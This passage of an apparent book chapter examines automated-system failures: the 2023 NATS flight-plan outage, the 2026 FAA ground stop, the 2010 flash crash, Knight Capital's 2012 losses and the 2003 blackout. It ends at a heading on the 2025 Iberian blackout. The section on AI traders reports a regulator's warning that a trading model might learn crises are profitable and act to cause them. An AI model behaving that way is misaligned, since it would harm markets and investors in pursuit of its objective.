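6. It took the next waypoint, DVL, meaning Deauville. Searching backwards, it went past the entry point at APSOV and on across the Atlantic until it found the letters DVL at Devil's Lake.
7. It tried to extract the route from APSOV to DVL. The exit now came before the entry, so there was no valid British section to extract.

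The code lacked an instruction to stop searching at the entry point. With that instruction, the software would have failed to find DVL in step 6 and tried the next waypoint, LGL. The airline had listed LGL, so the search would have succeeded. The repair NATS installed three weeks later stops the search at the entry point.

The failure required six conditions to occur together. If French Bee had listed SITET, for example, the search would have ended at step 4. The airline flew from Los Angeles to Paris regularly, but the exact track varied from day to day, and this combination had never come up before.

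At step 7 the software raised a critical exception, which a program does only when it has no acceptable way to continue. The main machine disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. Seconds later, the standby machine, which ran the same software on the same type of hardware, did the same. Its separate room, power supply and data feed would have protected it from a fire or an electrical fault, but not from a problem in the shared software.

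### The check that disappeared in 2021

The first investigations gave an incomplete explanation of the failure, tracing it to code that the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, had left out in 2018. In June 2024 a NATS engineer rebuilt the 2018 system in a simulator and gave it the French Bee plan. The rebuilt system sent the plan to be processed by hand and went on to the next one instead of stopping.

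The 2018 version also lacked the instruction to stop at the entry point. But it contained a separate check, unknown to NATS, that identified a route as invalid if the exit came before the entry. In 2021 Frequentis Comsoft rewrote much of the code to prepare for a new way of routing flights over Scotland, and the new version did not include the check. NATS tested the rewritten software with over 400,000 flight plans, including some with other kinds of duplicate waypoint, but none met all six conditions.

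The original omission had been harmless for about three years because other code made up for it. Nobody at NATS could have known that the rewrite removed the only protection, since NATS tested what the software did but did not inspect the code. Even a competent test of the new version against the old one would have revealed the difference only if it included the right flight plan.

This also weakens the record of 15 million plans as evidence that the rewritten software was reliable. The version that failed had been in use for at most 32 months, so the earlier plans had tested different code. NATS kept the figure because no such plan had arrived in the earlier years either, which is a fair way to estimate how rare the plan was.

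### Why the diagnosis took four hours

Flight plans reach the processing software through a message switch, which removes a plan from its queue only when the software confirms receipt. The software stopped before confirming receipt of the French Bee plan, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue. Whenever engineers restored the connection, the switch sent the plan again and the software stopped again.

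Staff had set up a second queue to hold back flight plans during the repair, but it held only newly arriving ones. The engineers believed the switch was sending nothing, so they ruled out a single bad plan as the cause and looked for more complicated faults. The software's simple log entry recorded when the failure happened but not which flight had caused it.

NATS passed the problem up through four levels of support, largely one at a time. Engineers on site tried to restart the software at 08:59 and a few minutes later telephoned a specialist, who was on call at home because of the holiday. After attempts to fix the problem remotely failed, he drove in through heavy traffic and arrived at 11:47. Restarting the hardware did not help either. NATS called its own design expert at 11:53 and the manufacturer at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure.

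Frequentis Comsoft had built both the switch and the processing software. Within 20 minutes its engineers worked out that staff should move the waiting messages into a separate queue. They could recommend this without yet knowing what was wrong with the flight plan. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, after tests and a further delay. The delay was partly because the software had started on a server without the password database and could not verify an engineer's correct password.

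The designers had allowed for a long repair by storing four hours of flight data in the controllers' system. But stored data goes out of date as aircraft change speed, height or route, and staff could type in only about 60 flight plans an hour. NATS therefore began to restrict traffic at 11:00, well before the data ran out. It allowed 360 flights an hour at first, then 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00, although staff managed to exempt another 365 flights during the day. The last restrictions ended at 18:03.

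### Who paid for the failure

About 5,600 flights used British airspace that day, roughly 2,000 fewer than NATS had forecast. The failure affected over 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, another 95,000 waited more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, and some passengers did not get home until the end of the week. While waiting at the airport, one disabled woman returning from Portugal could not get the wheelchair she had booked. She reached Britain after two days of waiting and had not fully recovered several months later.

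The Civil Aviation Authority's review panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines paid about £65 million. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its performance targets. NATS's share of the cost, *b* in the inequality used for Boeing, was therefore about 2%, excluding repairs, whereas Boeing bore most of the measurable cost of the MAX. Moral hazard is a more plausible concern here than in Boeing's case, although nothing in the investigations suggests that NATS knowingly accepted the flaw to save money.

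NATS calculated that processing 80% of the usual number of flight plans by hand in the busiest seven months would require about 200 extra staff, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. Even if the extra staff prevented the entire loss, they would pay for themselves only if failures of this size otherwise happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS added that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors. The panel accepted that neither cost nor safety justified full manual cover, but asked NATS to look for cheaper ways to keep more flights moving.

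### Stopping as a safe state

The shutdown did what its designers intended. No controller received a false route, and NATS found no safety incident resulting from the failure. But the shutdown replaced the risk of a collision with certain disruption for travellers, and the panel and NATS disagreed about whether this was necessary.

NATS argued that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. If it had skipped this plan, it might have skipped others too, and controllers could have encountered aircraft they had no information about. Frequentis Comsoft added that later messages often amend earlier ones, so losing the first message can corrupt the rest. NATS also said the software could not have passed the plan to a person, because the error prevented it from finishing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue.

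The panel thought that the system should have quarantined the plan. This would have required the software to do several things:

- record which message it was processing when the error occurred;
- move that message out of the queue without deleting it;
- alert a person to enter the flight by hand;
- hold any later changes to the same flight until that person had finished.

The aircraft was four hours away, so staff had plenty of time to type in one plan. A simple counter could have dealt with the worry about many faulty plans by stopping the whole system if, say, five failed within ten minutes.

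The tests of June 2024 strongly support the panel, because the 2018 software had sent the plan to a person and continued with the others, which NATS had said was impractical. NATS's argument may have been correct for the 2021 code as written, but if so, that code was badly designed. The repair of September 2023 removed one cause of critical exceptions but did not change what happens after one. The Civil Aviation Authority later said it would work with NATS to make sure the system could keep running after errors nobody had specified.

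Treating a shutdown as safe also affected how closely the regulator examined the software. The Civil Aviation Authority did not audit the 2021 rewrite because it considered the change unlikely to introduce significant safety risks. It was right about safety, but its audits gave little weight to the loss of capacity, so the software received less scrutiny than its importance to travellers deserved. The panel recommended that the regulator consider capacity when choosing what to audit.

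A shutdown is also safe only if something else can do the essential work for a while. Britain's controllers still had radar, radio and some usable flight data. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent fallback if all its flight-control computers shut down.

### Whether a separately written backup would help

NATS uses different programs side by side in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It used only one program for flight plans because of the cost of developing, connecting and approving a second. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic provider that used more than one for flight plans.

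The best-known test of this approach is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with 27 programs written by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million randomly generated cases and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

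Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once in two of them. Some students had made the same mistake in their geometry, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves.

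Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this should be expected even if the teams never communicate. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input *x*. The chance that one program fails on a random input is the average of *θ*, written E[*θ*]. The chance that two separately written programs both fail is

E[*θ*²] = E[*θ*]² + Var(*θ*).

If programs failed independently, there would be only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, and in practice some are much harder than others. Suppose one input in a million causes half of all teams' programs to fail, and the other inputs cause no failures. A single program fails on one input in two million. Two programs both fail on one input in four million, whereas if their failures were independent, they would both fail on one in four trillion.

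Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered the use of several program versions at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected to the experiment. He and his colleagues argued that the students' development process was not rigorous enough and that stricter rules would prevent many of the shared mistakes. They reported few shared faults in a later project in which six teams each wrote aircraft landing software in a different programming language. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether the programs failed independently, not whether the method was worth using.

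In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that two programs may fail together less often if their teams deliberately use different methods, because the inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for the other. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be small or even negative. If it is negative, the programs fail together less often than independence predicts. Relying on this requires evidence about the particular programs.

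Judging by Knight and Leveson's own data, separate programs help a great deal, though much less than they would if they failed independently. A majority vote among three of their programs reduced the average failure rate about 19-fold, compared with roughly 640-fold if failures had been independent. Their counts also imply that when one program failed, a second one chosen at random failed on the same case only about 2% of the time, whereas an identical copy would have failed every time.

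A backup chosen at random from such a group would therefore usually not have failed on the input that stopped the main program. These were small student programs, so the 2% figure does not apply directly to air traffic control. Also, a backup takes over only when the main program visibly fails. In most of the incidents that Prokop's team classified, the software produced wrong output rather than no output. To notice such errors, operators would need to compare the output of two programs continuously.

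A second team would have had a fair chance of handling the French Bee plan correctly, because NATS's design guide described the necessary logic and the team would only have had to follow it. Even the 2018 version could have served as a different backup for this plan, although it lacked the 2021 changes for the new Scottish routes. If the guide had omitted the case, both teams might well have omitted it too.

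Another, much simpler precaution would have been to keep the standby from processing a flight plan that had just stopped the main machine. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have ruled this out. Like NATS, it said the standby was mainly meant to protect against hardware failures.

### The American ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, a failure in the United States disrupted radar and radio, which the British failure had not affected. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, a flood of data, with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, reached old equipment on the FAA's telecommunications network. The flood disrupted radar feeds and communication with aircraft at 17 of the 22 centres that control flights between airports. The FAA halted departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m.

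About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, so controllers could still track aircraft and speak to pilots. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,460 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop. The ground stop also delayed more than 10,000 flights, according to Konkel's *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* (2026). Officials found no sign of an attack or of a link to a Microsoft outage earlier that week.

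In both countries, keeping aircraft on the ground protected the ones already flying, because controllers had fewer to handle with the equipment that still worked. The American case came closer to the limit of this approach. The British software had stopped by design and left the controllers' other tools intact, whereas the American failure was not designed to leave any particular radio or radar working. Enough of the network survived for the aircraft to land safely, but we can't tell from one event how much would survive another flood.

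Investigators soon found excess network traffic at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router, a device that automatically chooses where to send data on a network. The network recovered when L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA then switched off the broadcast function on the routers where the trouble had begun, and on about 60 similar ones as a precaution.

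Later accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch of one circuit from copper wire to fibre. It had asked the manufacturer for a software change (Hanson (2026), *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The next day the head of the FAA told Congress that installing a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line had caused the disruption (Scripps News (2026), *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that inadequate monitoring of the network had also contributed (Airways Magazine, *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*).

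These explanations are compatible, but each organisation has a reason to stress the part that another is responsible for. The FAA at first blamed its old network and said its modernisation work was not at fault. The later findings make it hard to separate the two, because the trouble apparently began when L3Harris connected new equipment to the old network.

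## Automated trading in 2010 and 2012

Financial markets have no reserve like the four hours of stored data that British air traffic controllers could fall back on when their flight-plan software stopped in 2023. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within 36 minutes. On 1 August 2012, one firm lost over $460 million through 45 minutes of unintended trading. In both cases, programs traded faster than anyone could work out what they were doing.

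### Why programs replaced human traders

A market needs someone ready to buy when others want to sell. Market makers do this and earn the spread, the gap between their buying price and their slightly higher selling price. A program costs less than a trader and can revise its prices in a fraction of a second, so its owner can afford a narrower spread. In 2011 Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld published a study of the New York Stock Exchange, which had automated its quotes in 2003, a few stocks at a time. They found that algorithmic trading increased and spreads narrowed, mainly for large stocks. But prices were generally rising in the years they studied, and they left open whether the benefit would last in a falling market.

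Large investors use trading programs too. A pension fund that offered billions of dollars' worth of shares at once would drive down the price it received for them. The CFTC, the American futures regulator, explains that execution programs therefore divide a large order into many small ones, often without human intervention.

Speed matters because a quoted price can go out of date. Suppose a market maker offers shares at £5.00, and a related price then moves so that they are worth £5.01. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer while rival firms send orders to buy at £5.00. The exchange acts on whichever message arrives first, so if a rival's order arrives before the cancellation, the market maker sells each share for a penny less than it is worth.

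Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using London Stock Exchange messages, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel that ordinary market data omit. They found about one race a minute in each FTSE 100 stock. A race most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step in price), but Aquilina and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating from London, that races were worth around $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets. Races cost investors about 50p on a £10,000 trade, which is small enough that investors may still be better off than they were with human market makers.

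Firms pay for early access to price data and place their computers next to the exchange's own to win trading races, as NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* describes. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, long enough for 20,000 such races one after another, so a firm that wants to compete has to leave the decision to a program. Even an automatic safety check can cost the firm money if it delays each order by a few microseconds and rivals don't use one.

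### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling on May 6, 2010, because of worries about Greek debt. Staff of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulates share trading, reconstructed the afternoon in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. An E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas selling as many contracts on an earlier day had taken the company over five hours, using a combination of manual trading and programs that did consider price and time.

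Volume is normally a fair guide to how much a market can absorb. It becomes a poor one when traders resell the same contracts to one another. Let *B* be the volume per minute without the program, and let each contract it sells add *k* contracts to total volume, counting its own sale and the resales. If volume settles at *V*, then

*V* = *B* + 0.09*kV*, so *V* = *B*/(1 − 0.09*k*).

With no resales, *k* is 1 and the program sells about 0.1*B* a minute. If *k* is 5, it sells 0.16*B*, and if *k* is 10, it sells 0.9*B*. If *k* is above about 11, volume never settles, and the program sells faster and faster until it runs out of contracts. These values of *k* are invented, but high-frequency traders did resell contracts. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

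Meanwhile, buyers were withdrawing. Many firms had set their programs to pause after an unusually sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but when many paused together, the market lost most of its buyers. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the E-mini ranged from 1,143.75 to 1,056 in that hour, a difference of nearly 8%.

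An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange's software pauses trading when waiting orders would push the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The market reopened with an auction at 2:45:33. The price steadied and by 3:08 was nearly back to its earlier level.

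Many individual shares kept falling after futures prices had begun to recover. Falling prices had triggered customers' standing instructions to sell, and few real buyers were left. The rules required market makers to quote a price at all times but, through a design omission, did not require the price to be realistic. Some market makers therefore entered placeholder bids as low as one cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, had traded at around $40 that day but sold for one cent at 2:47:54. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges later cancelled such trades.

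### The dispute over causes

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every regular E-mini trade during stock market hours on the day of the crash and the three days before, covering over 15,000 accounts. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. This group's share of volume fell from 34% to 29% on the day of the crash, but the relation between its purchases and price changes hardly altered while prices fell. Its trading programs kept buying and selling quickly and never held much.

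High-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, so the price had to drop until others were willing to buy them. If this explanation is right, inspecting each firm's program would not have revealed the danger, because the price could fall this way without any program malfunctioning.

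This confirmation is only partly independent of the official account, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of the paper and Kirilenko had worked for the CFTC. The paper also relies on completed trades, so it cannot show who withdrew orders. According to CME Group, the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and the fund sold more than half of them after the pause, while the price was recovering. Its selling therefore cannot explain the fall on its own. The selling probably did far more damage when buyers were scarce, which would also explain why the same program did no visible harm minutes later.

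In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in west London, with spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. His program kept large sell orders a few price steps from the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, to give a false impression of supply. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that on 6 May 2010 these orders made up 20–29% of all waiting sell orders. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

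But he cancelled the orders at 2:40, about five minutes before the low. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he activated the program some 3,653 times over several years, including on the two previous days. Neither of those days had a flash crash. His orders may have made a fragile market more fragile, but they were not enough to cause a crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, so the court did not have to decide what had caused the crash. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

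### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones to send to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a routine update to SMARS went wrong.

SMARS still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The move disabled the check, which did no harm as long as Power Peg stayed inactive.

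In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting in each order, called a flag, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. Starting on 27 July, a technician copied the new code to the eight servers in stages but missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

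From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag triggered Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.

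Senior staff soon saw a huge position growing, but the account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. They had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

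On 1 August 2012, SMARS, Knight Capital's automated order router, made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It first estimated its loss at $440 million, and the SEC later put it at over $460 million. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million within days, and it merged with a rival, Getco, in 2013.

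In 2010 the programs of many firms interacted badly, and no firm could have found the danger by testing only its own. Knight could have prevented its 2012 failure by comparing the software on its eight servers. Knight's 2005 code change resembles the 2021 rewrite of the British flight-plan software, since both removed a protection without anyone noticing. The fall in futures in 2010 ended after an automatic pause, while in 2012 people intervened and made things worse because they had misunderstood the fault.

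Knight's owners bore most of the loss, so the firm's share, *b* in the inequality used for Boeing, was close to 1. Knight, like Boeing, was still not careful enough. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It corrected that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### Limits on each firm's orders

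Since 2011, an SEC rule against this kind of accident had required brokers to automatically block orders that appeared erroneous or exceeded preset financial limits. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, after an assessment that did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

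Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the trading within about a second. Even a $200 million limit would have stopped it in under a minute and a half, with a loss of about $14 million if losses grew in proportion to the position. Because the rule requiring such checks applies to every broker, none can gain a speed advantage by leaving the check out.

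How well trading limits work still depends on how firms set them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The trader was able to dismiss a warning without reading all of it. British regulators, who fined the firm in 2024, found that its controls had blocked $255 billion of the order but let the remaining $189 billion through to a trading program. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares, and European share prices dropped briefly before the trader cancelled the order.

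### Halts and price bands

After the flash crash, CME Group (2010) asked regulators to require short pauses like its own in the share markets, and the same price limits everywhere. The market-wide halt then in force had not been triggered, because it required a fall of 10% in the Dow Jones index, or 20% after 2:30 p.m., and the index had fallen about 9%. CME Group also pointed out that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture and other shares, orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers. The regulators did not find this to be a dominant cause, and CME had an interest in directing attention away from futures.

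From June 2010, exchanges paused trading for five minutes in any large stock that moved 10% within five minutes. Regulators also banned the placeholder quotes. In 2013, price bands began to replace the pauses. For most of the day, a large company's shares cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The SEC also lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

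On 24 August 2015, after steep falls in China, the price bands contributed to the disorder. The worst trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and are traded like a share. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price in line with its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many shares had not yet opened or were halted, so these firms could not reliably value the funds or offset their risk, and many stopped buying. The funds fell, hit their own bands and were halted too. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 funds and shares. One Vanguard fund of consumer goods companies fell 32%, while the shares it held fell about 9%.

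The bands worked as intended, but their designers had planned mainly for one security moving wildly while others traded normally. The 2010 pause was easier to design well because all E-mini trading took place on one exchange, where orders could accumulate for five seconds and then meet in one auction. In 2015, each halt deprived traders of a price they needed to value other assets. Exchanges later coordinated how securities reopen after a halt.

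China's market-wide trading halts worked badly in January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. After the first halt, investors had good reason to sell before a second one prevented them from doing so. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. American market-wide halts worked much better in March 2020, when trading stopped four times and resumed in an orderly way each time. The first two American thresholds are six percentage points apart, compared with two in China, which gives investors less reason to rush to sell.

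### AI traders that share a model

Price bands and trading halts rely on buyers returning once they have had time to think. Buyers might not return if most trading firms take advice from the same AI model. Suppose 20 firms each want to sell heavily on one day in ten. If they decide independently, ten or more will sell heavily on the same day about once in 140,000 days. If they all follow one model, all 20 will do so on one day in ten. Real firms would fall between these cases, because they give a model different instructions and data and start with different holdings.

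In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models or data could take similar positions and react to stress in the same way. It also said that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see what happened, and urged them to run stress tests designed for AI.

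The best direct evidence so far is more reassuring. In 2025 Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve repeated classic experiments on herd behaviour, using language models instead of people. Each participant received private information about an asset, saw what earlier participants had done, and chose whether to trade. The models relied mainly on their own information and copied others less than people had. However, the researchers could make them follow the herd by explicitly guiding them towards maximising profit.

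This experiment tests whether models imitate one another. Models that share a flaw can also fail together without imitation if they all misread the same news at once, which would be a common-cause failure. A test for that would give many firms' systems the same bad news and count how many tried to sell. Regulators would also need to know which firms use which models. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI.

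## The blackouts of 2003 and 2025

Operators cannot pause a power grid for five minutes, as a stock exchange can pause trading, because generators must produce electricity at the moment customers use it. On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power, and on 28 April 2025 all of mainland Spain and Portugal did. In both blackouts, automatic devices disconnected lines and generators much faster than operators could follow.

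### How a grid stays stable

Grid operators must keep frequency and voltage steady. Frequency is the number of cycles alternating current completes per second, normally 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. It falls when customers use more power than generators produce, and rises when they use less. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the energy that alternating current stores in the electric and magnetic fields around equipment. Supplying reactive power raises voltage, and absorbing it lowers voltage. Reactive power does not travel far on a busy grid, so operators must balance it locally.

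Operators also have little control over which lines the power takes. Power divides among all the available lines, and when one line fails, its share moves to the others immediately. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes the industry's main precaution, the "N-1 criterion". Operators must run the grid so that it could survive the loss of its most important line or generator. After such a loss, they have 30 minutes to adjust the grid so that it could survive another.

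When a power line touches a tree, thirty minutes is far too long to wait, because a huge current flows to the ground and can start a fire or wreck equipment. A protective relay detects the change and opens the line's circuit breakers, often in less than a tenth of a second. No person can react that fast, so engineers leave the decision to the relay.

The most common type of relay divides the voltage *V* by the current *I* to get the apparent impedance *Z*. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so *Z* drops sharply. The relay compares *Z* with three settings, or zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and acts at once. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and acts after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and acts after a second or two, as a backup in case the equipment closer to the fault fails.

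### The silent alarm failure in Ohio

FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, relied on a computer system to alert its operators when a line disconnected or a voltage left its normal range. The alarm program stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003. The rest of the system kept collecting correct data, but the operators were used to waiting for alarms and did not know that the alarms had stopped. FirstEnergy had not set up an alert for a failure of the alarm program.

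Unprocessed data piled up, and the main server failed at 2:41. The backup took over everything, including the stalled alarm program, and failed 13 minutes later, much as the British standby machine did in 2023 when it processed the same flight plan as the main one. Computer staff received automatic messages about the servers and restarted the main one at 3:08. Their checks showed every program running, so they thought they had solved the problem. But the alarm program was still frozen, and they did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving.

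Engineers at GE Energy, which made the system, needed about eight weeks to find the fault. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), they searched roughly a million lines of code and could reproduce the failure only by slowing the program down. The fault was a race condition, the same kind that disrupted Amazon's cloud service in 2025. A coding error let two processes write to the same data at once if their timing matched to within milliseconds, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

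GE's customers had run the software for over three million hours without this fault appearing. By the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above one failure per million hours. GE had more than 100 customers for the system, and 100 installations running continuously accumulate 876,000 hours a year, so the record was compatible with a failure at one of them about every 14 months. GE's manager doubted that more testing would have found the fault, which is plausible. But a simple program that checked whether the alarm function was still responding could have warned the operators even if nobody had found the fault.

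People also warned FirstEnergy's operators. At 2:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, telephoned to say that a line the two companies shared had briefly disconnected. AEP called again at 3:19, and the FirstEnergy operator replied that there had been no alarm, so there was no problem. This was automation bias, although here the operators trusted the absence of an alarm. AEP's staff had confirmation from a technician at the site but still dismissed some of the evidence as a fluke.

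The task force traced the loss of four major lines:

| Line | Disconnected at | Load, as a share of its emergency rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 3:05:41 p.m. | 44% | Tree |
| Hanna–Juniper | 3:32:03 p.m. | 88% | Tree |
| Star–South Canton | 3:41:35 p.m. | 93% | Tree |
| Sammis–Star | 4:05:57 p.m. | about 120% | Relay responded to overload as if it were a fault |

The task force mainly blamed the trees, which FirstEnergy had allowed to grow into the space below the lines. Power lines sag when they get hot, but all three lines that hit trees were carrying less than their rated load.

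After losing the first line, FirstEnergy no longer met the N-1 criterion. The second line failed 26 minutes later, within the 30 minutes allowed for recovery, but the control room operators had not begun to recover because they did not know the first line had failed. The regional coordinator, MISO, could not make up for their lack of awareness because its own analysis software was not working properly, partly for want of data showing that another utility's line was out of service.

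At 3:42 an operator told the computer staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers." They discussed restarting the whole system, which fixed the alarms when they tried it the next morning. The operators decided against it because they would have had even less information during the restart. Smaller lines around Akron were already overloading and failing. At 3:46 an operator at the Perry nuclear plant called for the third time to warn that the plant was close to disconnecting.

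FirstEnergy could still have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off some of its customers, which engineers call load-shedding. The task force calculated that shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05:57 would have been enough. That was about 2.4% of the load the blackout eventually affected. But FirstEnergy had no equipment to do this automatically when voltage fell, and its operators did not understand the emergency well enough to do it by hand. The task force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines, since fear of either could make them hesitate.

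### From Ohio to New York in seven minutes

No tree touched the Sammis–Star line, but it was carrying about 120% of its rated current, and the voltage at one end had fallen to about 91% of normal. The ratio *V*/*I* was therefore about 0.91/1.2, or three-quarters, of its value at full rated load. That was low enough to fall within zone 3, so the relay disconnected the line, as its settings required. The settings did not allow for a heavy overload at low voltage, which such a relay cannot distinguish from a distant short circuit.

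Over the next five minutes, zone 3 relays, and zone 2 relays that engineers had set to reach just as far, disconnected 13 more important lines. As each line disconnected, its power moved to the remaining lines. At 4:10:38 the last major line connecting northern Ohio to Pennsylvania disconnected. Power for Cleveland and Detroit then surged the long way round Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 MW to 3,700 MW. More relays responded to the surge as if it were a fault and cut the north-east off from the rest of the eastern grid. The separated area had too little generation, and much of that area's grid collapsed.

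By 4:13 p.m., 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout affected 61,800 MW of load, and some American customers had no power for four days. The task force cited estimates that the blackout cost the United States alone $4 billion to $10 billion.

The task force was certain that the relays greatly expanded the blackout and made it spread faster, though they did not start it. Without the zone 3 disconnections, the overloaded lines might have held for 15 minutes to an hour, long enough for operators to recognise the problem and shed load. One smaller line did carry 160–180% of its normal rating for 20 minutes. Zone 3 existed as a safeguard in case other equipment failed, so its role in the blackout illustrates Perrow's warning about safety devices.

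The task force's first recommendation was to make the industry's reliability standards mandatory, with penalties. Congress did so in 2005. Later standards required utilities to keep trees clear of major lines and set relays to tolerate heavier overloads.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

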